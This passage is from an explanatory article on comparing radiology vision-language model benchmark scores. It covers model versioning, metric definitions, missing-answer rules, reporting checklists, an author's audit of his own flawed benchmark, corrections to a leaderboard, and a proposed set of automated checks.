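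The prompt is often in an appendix, but the code that builds the request is better evidence of what the model received. A model's name should include a version or date, as in "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", because a company can change the model behind a general name. Settings such as thinking mode can also change the result. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measure how often a model changes its answer to a yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray when the question is reworded. In August 2026, their laboratory tested newer models on the 500 hardest questions from each of three datasets. The correct answer to all 500 questions from the Vietnamese dataset, VinDr-CXR, was "yes". According to the results file from PSF-Med (2026), Claude Opus 5 got 15.0% of them right with its thinking mode off and 32.8% with adaptive thinking, so two papers that named only "Claude Opus 5" could have reported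 either figure.

To compare the labels, the reader needs each paper's section on the reference standard and, if possible, the label file. These should show who or what produced the labels, which part of the report they came from, and how the team counted uncertain findings.

The same metric name can refer to different calculations. Sadanandan and Behzadan define the flip rate as the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer, but the heading of their main results table describes a rate per rewording. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four rewordings each, and 40 of the 400 rewordings change its answer. The rate per rewording is 10%. The rate per question is 10% if the changes all fall on the same ten questions, but 40% if each falls on a different question. The PSF-Med (2026) leaderboard uses the rate per rewording.

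Averaging rules can also change a ranking. The leaderboard's maintainers leave a dataset out of a model's average if the model answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions, because a model that always says "yes" never changes its answer. Without this rule, MedGemma-1.5-4B would move from fourth place to first and LLaVA-Rad from fifth to second. Shared metric code resolves such differences only if both papers name the same version.

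Finally, the reader should check how each paper handled missing and unreadable answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, depending on the model. In the August tests, Kimi K3 often reached its output limit while still reasoning, and the team could score only 474 of its 500 answers to the hardest MIMIC-CXR questions. It got 66.9% of those right, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with adaptive thinking, which answered all 500 and got 63.8% right. If the 26 missing answers counted as wrong, Kimi K3 would score 63.4%, just behind Claude Opus 5. A paper may state its rule for such answers in its methods, in a table footnote or only in the code that reads the replies.

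### How often the answers are missing

Mehmood and colleagues checked which evaluation measures 13 studies of medical VLMs reported. The models date from 2020 to 2024.

| Measure | Studies reporting it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Labels from CheXpert or CheXbert | 6 |
| BLEU or ROUGE | 4 |
| Assessment by human experts | 4 |
| BERTScore | 1 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0 |

In Mehmood and colleagues' sample of 13 studies, only 18 of the 78 possible pairs share either BLEU/ROUGE or CheXpert-type labels. Even these pairs may not be comparable, because CheXpert-type labels are used both to classify images and to check generated reports. The studies also had different tasks, and BLEU does not apply to five of them. The researchers warn that these figures describe their sample, not the whole field.

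A larger review, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), examined 246 radiology studies published between the end of November 2022 and the end of 2024. All of them named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version, 35.8% gave the date it was used and 41.1% gave the full prompts. For two of these studies picked at random, both would give the exact version about 8% of the time, and both would give the full prompts about 17% of the time.

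The share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after July 2024, when a reporting guideline for language models appeared. This is weak evidence about the guideline's effect, because the later period lasted only five months and researchers had probably finished many of those studies before they could read it.

### An author audits his own benchmark

A paper can answer all of these questions and still be wrong. Kozłowski (2026) audited his own benchmark in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, which describes the project as it stood on 27 July 2026. The benchmark compared two prompts for writing radiology reports, A and B, on five families of VLMs, using 30 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, for a planned total of 300 requests (30 × 5 × 2). While correcting the manuscript before submission, he found discrepancies and traced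 them through the code, image headers, output files and statistics.

The most damaging error was that all 60 requests to Claude, 30 labelled A and 30 labelled B, used the default prompt, C. One part of the program copied the default prompt when it started, and the requests to Claude used that copy. A later step changed the original but not the copy. The file names and progress messages still showed A and B, so the experiment appeared to have tested both prompts.

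The models received four X-rays with reversed polarity, and the headers of those four did not record the view. A fifth image was a side view, although the study was supposed to use only frontal images. The 30 X-ray studies came from 28 patients, so they were not 30 independent cases. The program had also selected cases from both the validation and test sets, and nobody had recorded which set each case came from.

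Of the 300 requests, 297 produced a report. One file was missing and two were empty, although the empty ones were recorded as successful in the log.

The statistics then compared results from different cases. The original program deleted missing results separately for each combination of model and prompt, then cut all the lists to the same length. If one list covers cases 1, 2 and 3 and another lacks case 2, the second entry is case 2 in the first list but case 3 in the other, and every later pair is mismatched too.

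Kozłowski corrected this by matching results by case and finding. Of the 420 combinations of case and finding, 369 had a result for all ten model-prompt combinations. Cochran's Q, which measures how much the ten success rates differ, rose from 154.73 to 182.29. Of the 45 pairwise comparisons, 20 were significant after correction for multiple testing, compared with 18 in the original analysis. These changes were small, and a reader could easily have taken the corrected analysis as confirmation of the original result.

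| Problem | Could Kozłowski correct it from the saved files? |
|---|---|
| Wrongly paired results | Yes, because each result had a case and a finding |
| Wrong count of reports | Yes, from the files |
| Prompt C in place of A and B | No, because Claude never received A or B |
| Reversed X-rays | No, because the models never received the correct images |
| Mixture of test and validation cases | Not from the released files, though someone with access to the restricted data might |
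| Unchecked labels | No, because nobody had compared them with human readings |

The last row concerns the scoring. A language model extracted the findings from each generated report, but it received only the first 4,000 characters of five long reports. The results also depended on how the program counted labels. Which prompt scored better changed for one model when Kozłowski left out the label "No Finding", and for another when he counted uncertain statements as positive.

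He withdrew the ranking of the models and the claim that prompt B reduced invented findings. The corrected statistics accurately describe the saved table, but its columns do not represent the experiment in the paper. Removing the faulty images and the Claude results would have left 330 complete combinations from 24 studies. He decided against publishing a new ranking from these because he would have chosen the cases after seeing the defects, and the labels would still have been unchecked.

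This is one small project, so it can't show how common such errors are. Kozłowski designed the project, audited it and judged the claims himself, and no one has repeated the audit. He inferred the prompt error from the code because the project had not saved the requests. The inference seems sound, since the code would behave the same way every time.

The case also shows why readers should check the date of a data archive. After the author corrected the manuscript, the public archive still contained old model names, tables and figures, so anyone who downloaded it would have received results he no longer supported.

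### Corrections to the PSF-Med leaderboard

Sadanandan and Behzadan's laboratory published its corrections with the results. According to the August file, earlier scripts had "forged every reference to 'yes'", so a correct "no" counted as an error and accuracy was the share of questions to which the model answered "yes". The table shows GPT-5-mini's results on the hardest questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, April preprint | Accuracy, August file | Share of "yes" answers, August file |
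|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 52.0% | 68.2% | 58.8% |
| PadChest | 5.6% | 80.4% | 20.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 9.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

On PadChest, the wrong references would have lowered a score of 80.4% to 20.8%. They probably explain much of the preprint's very low score, but perhaps not all of it, because the team also chose a new set of 500 hardest questions for the August tests. On VinDr-CXR, "yes" really is the right answer to every question in the new set, so the file labels the 4.2% as sensitivity only.

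The other correction fixed a mislabelled model. The version of the file dated 5 August listed GPT-5-mini's responses as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the team replaced them two days later. In the corrected data, rewording changes GPT-5-mini's answer 5.9% of the time and Sol's 9.7% of the time, so the mistake would have made Sol look more consistent than it is. A paper that copied Sol's score on 6 August would still contain the wrong number. Anyone who quotes a leaderboard should therefore record the date and, if there is one, the version.

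The file also includes a repeat run, which few papers provide. When GPT-5-mini received the same MIMIC-CXR questions and images a second time, 7.5% of its answers changed, compared with 11.2% when the questions were reworded. Much of the measured sensitivity to wording could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. No other model in the August tests had a repeat run, so small differences between their flip rates are hard to interpret.

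### What reporting checklists ask for

Several groups have written checklists of what a paper should report. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, give 44 items for imaging studies. For each item, researchers answer yes, no or not applicable, and for a "yes" they are encouraged to add the page and line. The items cover most of what a reader needs to compare two results:

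- window settings, resizing and changes in bit depth
- scanner maker, slice thickness and other acquisition settings
- the source of the reference labels and the agreement between annotators
- whether images of one patient appear in more than one part of the data
- the handling of missing data
- the metrics, their uncertainty and the availability of the code.

Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, present STARD-AI as a minimum set of reporting criteria for studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to the checklist that accompanies the *AUDIT-AI* study protocol, 14 of its 40 items are new and four are revised from the 2015 version for ordinary tests. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental radiologists, lists the origin of the data, annotation,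 preprocessing and testing on outside data among the points that STARD-AI emphasises.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, by Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and task. A study of a VLM that diagnoses disease from X-rays could reasonably use all three checklists, since CLAIM covers the images, STARD-AI the diagnostic test and TRIPOD-LLM the language model.

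Researchers often leave out items on reporting checklists. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier reviews of how well studies followed the checklist's 2020 version. Across 421 studies, the median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Eleven items, including the handling of missing data and measures of statistical uncertainty, were missing from at least half of the studies they applied to. Compliance was higher after 2020 than before, but did not rise significantly in the years that followed.

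Even a complete checklist shows only that the paper contains a description, which may be wrong. Kozłowski could have printed prompts A and B in full, ticked the box for prompts and given the right page number, even though the requests to Claude used prompt C. A checklist also can't show that an X-ray was inverted or that a file held another model's answers. Finding such errors requires the saved requests, images and responses.

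### Checks that a computer could run

Kozłowski proposes a "benchmark contract", a set of conditions that software checks while the test runs. If a condition fails, the software stops and no result reaches the paper. Many of the checks use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and almost any change to a file changes its hash.

| Part of the contract | What the software would check or record | State of the code |
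|---|---|---|
| Cases | Patient, source and data split of every case | Partial |
| Images | Polarity, rendering settings and a hash of the final picture | Partial |
| Prompts | The text and hash of each request as the program sends it | Tested on artificial requests |
| Models | The name requested and the exact version the company's service returned | Description only |
| Outputs | One record per planned request, with empty, blocked and shortened replies kept separate | Tested on artificial records |
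| Labels | Reference labels, extracted labels and the extractor's raw replies | Description only |
| Analysis | Matching by case and finding, with a stated rule for missing results | Partial |
| Release | Tables, figures and archive built from the same results | Working for this project, though some numbers in the text still need manual updating |

The prompt check would have caught the error in Claude's requests immediately because the hashes for A and B would have been identical. The model check might have caught the mix-up between GPT-5-mini and Sol if the company's service returned the model's name with each reply.

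All 36 of the project's tests pass, but they use artificial records and summary figures. Nobody has yet run a new benchmark under the whole contract, so its rate of false alarms and missed errors is unknown. Kozłowski also wrote the rules after finding the errors, so it is unsurprising that the rules would detect them. The contract does not protect against deliberate fraud, and a hash cannot show that an image is correct, because an inverted X-ray also has a valid hash.

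The most useful parts take little enough work that teams could adopt them without waiting for a full trial. A team could publish a hash for each image and prompt with its results. A reader with two papers could then confirm in seconds that both models received the same input. If the hashes differed, the reader couldn't tell from them whether one pixel had changed or the image had a completely different window.

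### A checklist for two papers

If every answer below is "yes", the reader can compare the scores directly. A question that the papers leave unanswered should count as "no". Published counts are often enough to correct for differences in the metric or in how missing model answers were scored, but different images or prompts usually require a new test.

| Question | What "yes" requires | What to do if the answer is "no" |
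|---|---|---|
| Same cases? | Same dataset version, case list and unit of counting | Compare only the shared cases, if both papers give results for each case |
| Same rendering? | Same window, polarity, image size and choice of slices | Look for a test of both models under one rendering |
| Same prompt and comparable settings? | Same wording, order of options and accompanying text, with exact model versions and settings stated | Treat each score as the result for that model with that prompt and those settings |
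| Same labels? | Same source, definitions and rule for uncertain findings | Compare models within each paper, not scores between papers |
| Same metric? | Same formula, code version and averaging | Recalculate from the counts or individual results |
| Same rule for missing answers? | Same treatment of refusals, unreadable replies and failed requests | Count all missing answers as wrong in both papers and see whether the order changes |
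| Larger than chance? | A paired test on the shared cases, and a gap larger than the variation between repeated runs | Treat the two models as tied |
| Up to date? | Paper, archive and leaderboard agree, with no later correction | Use the latest version and record its date |
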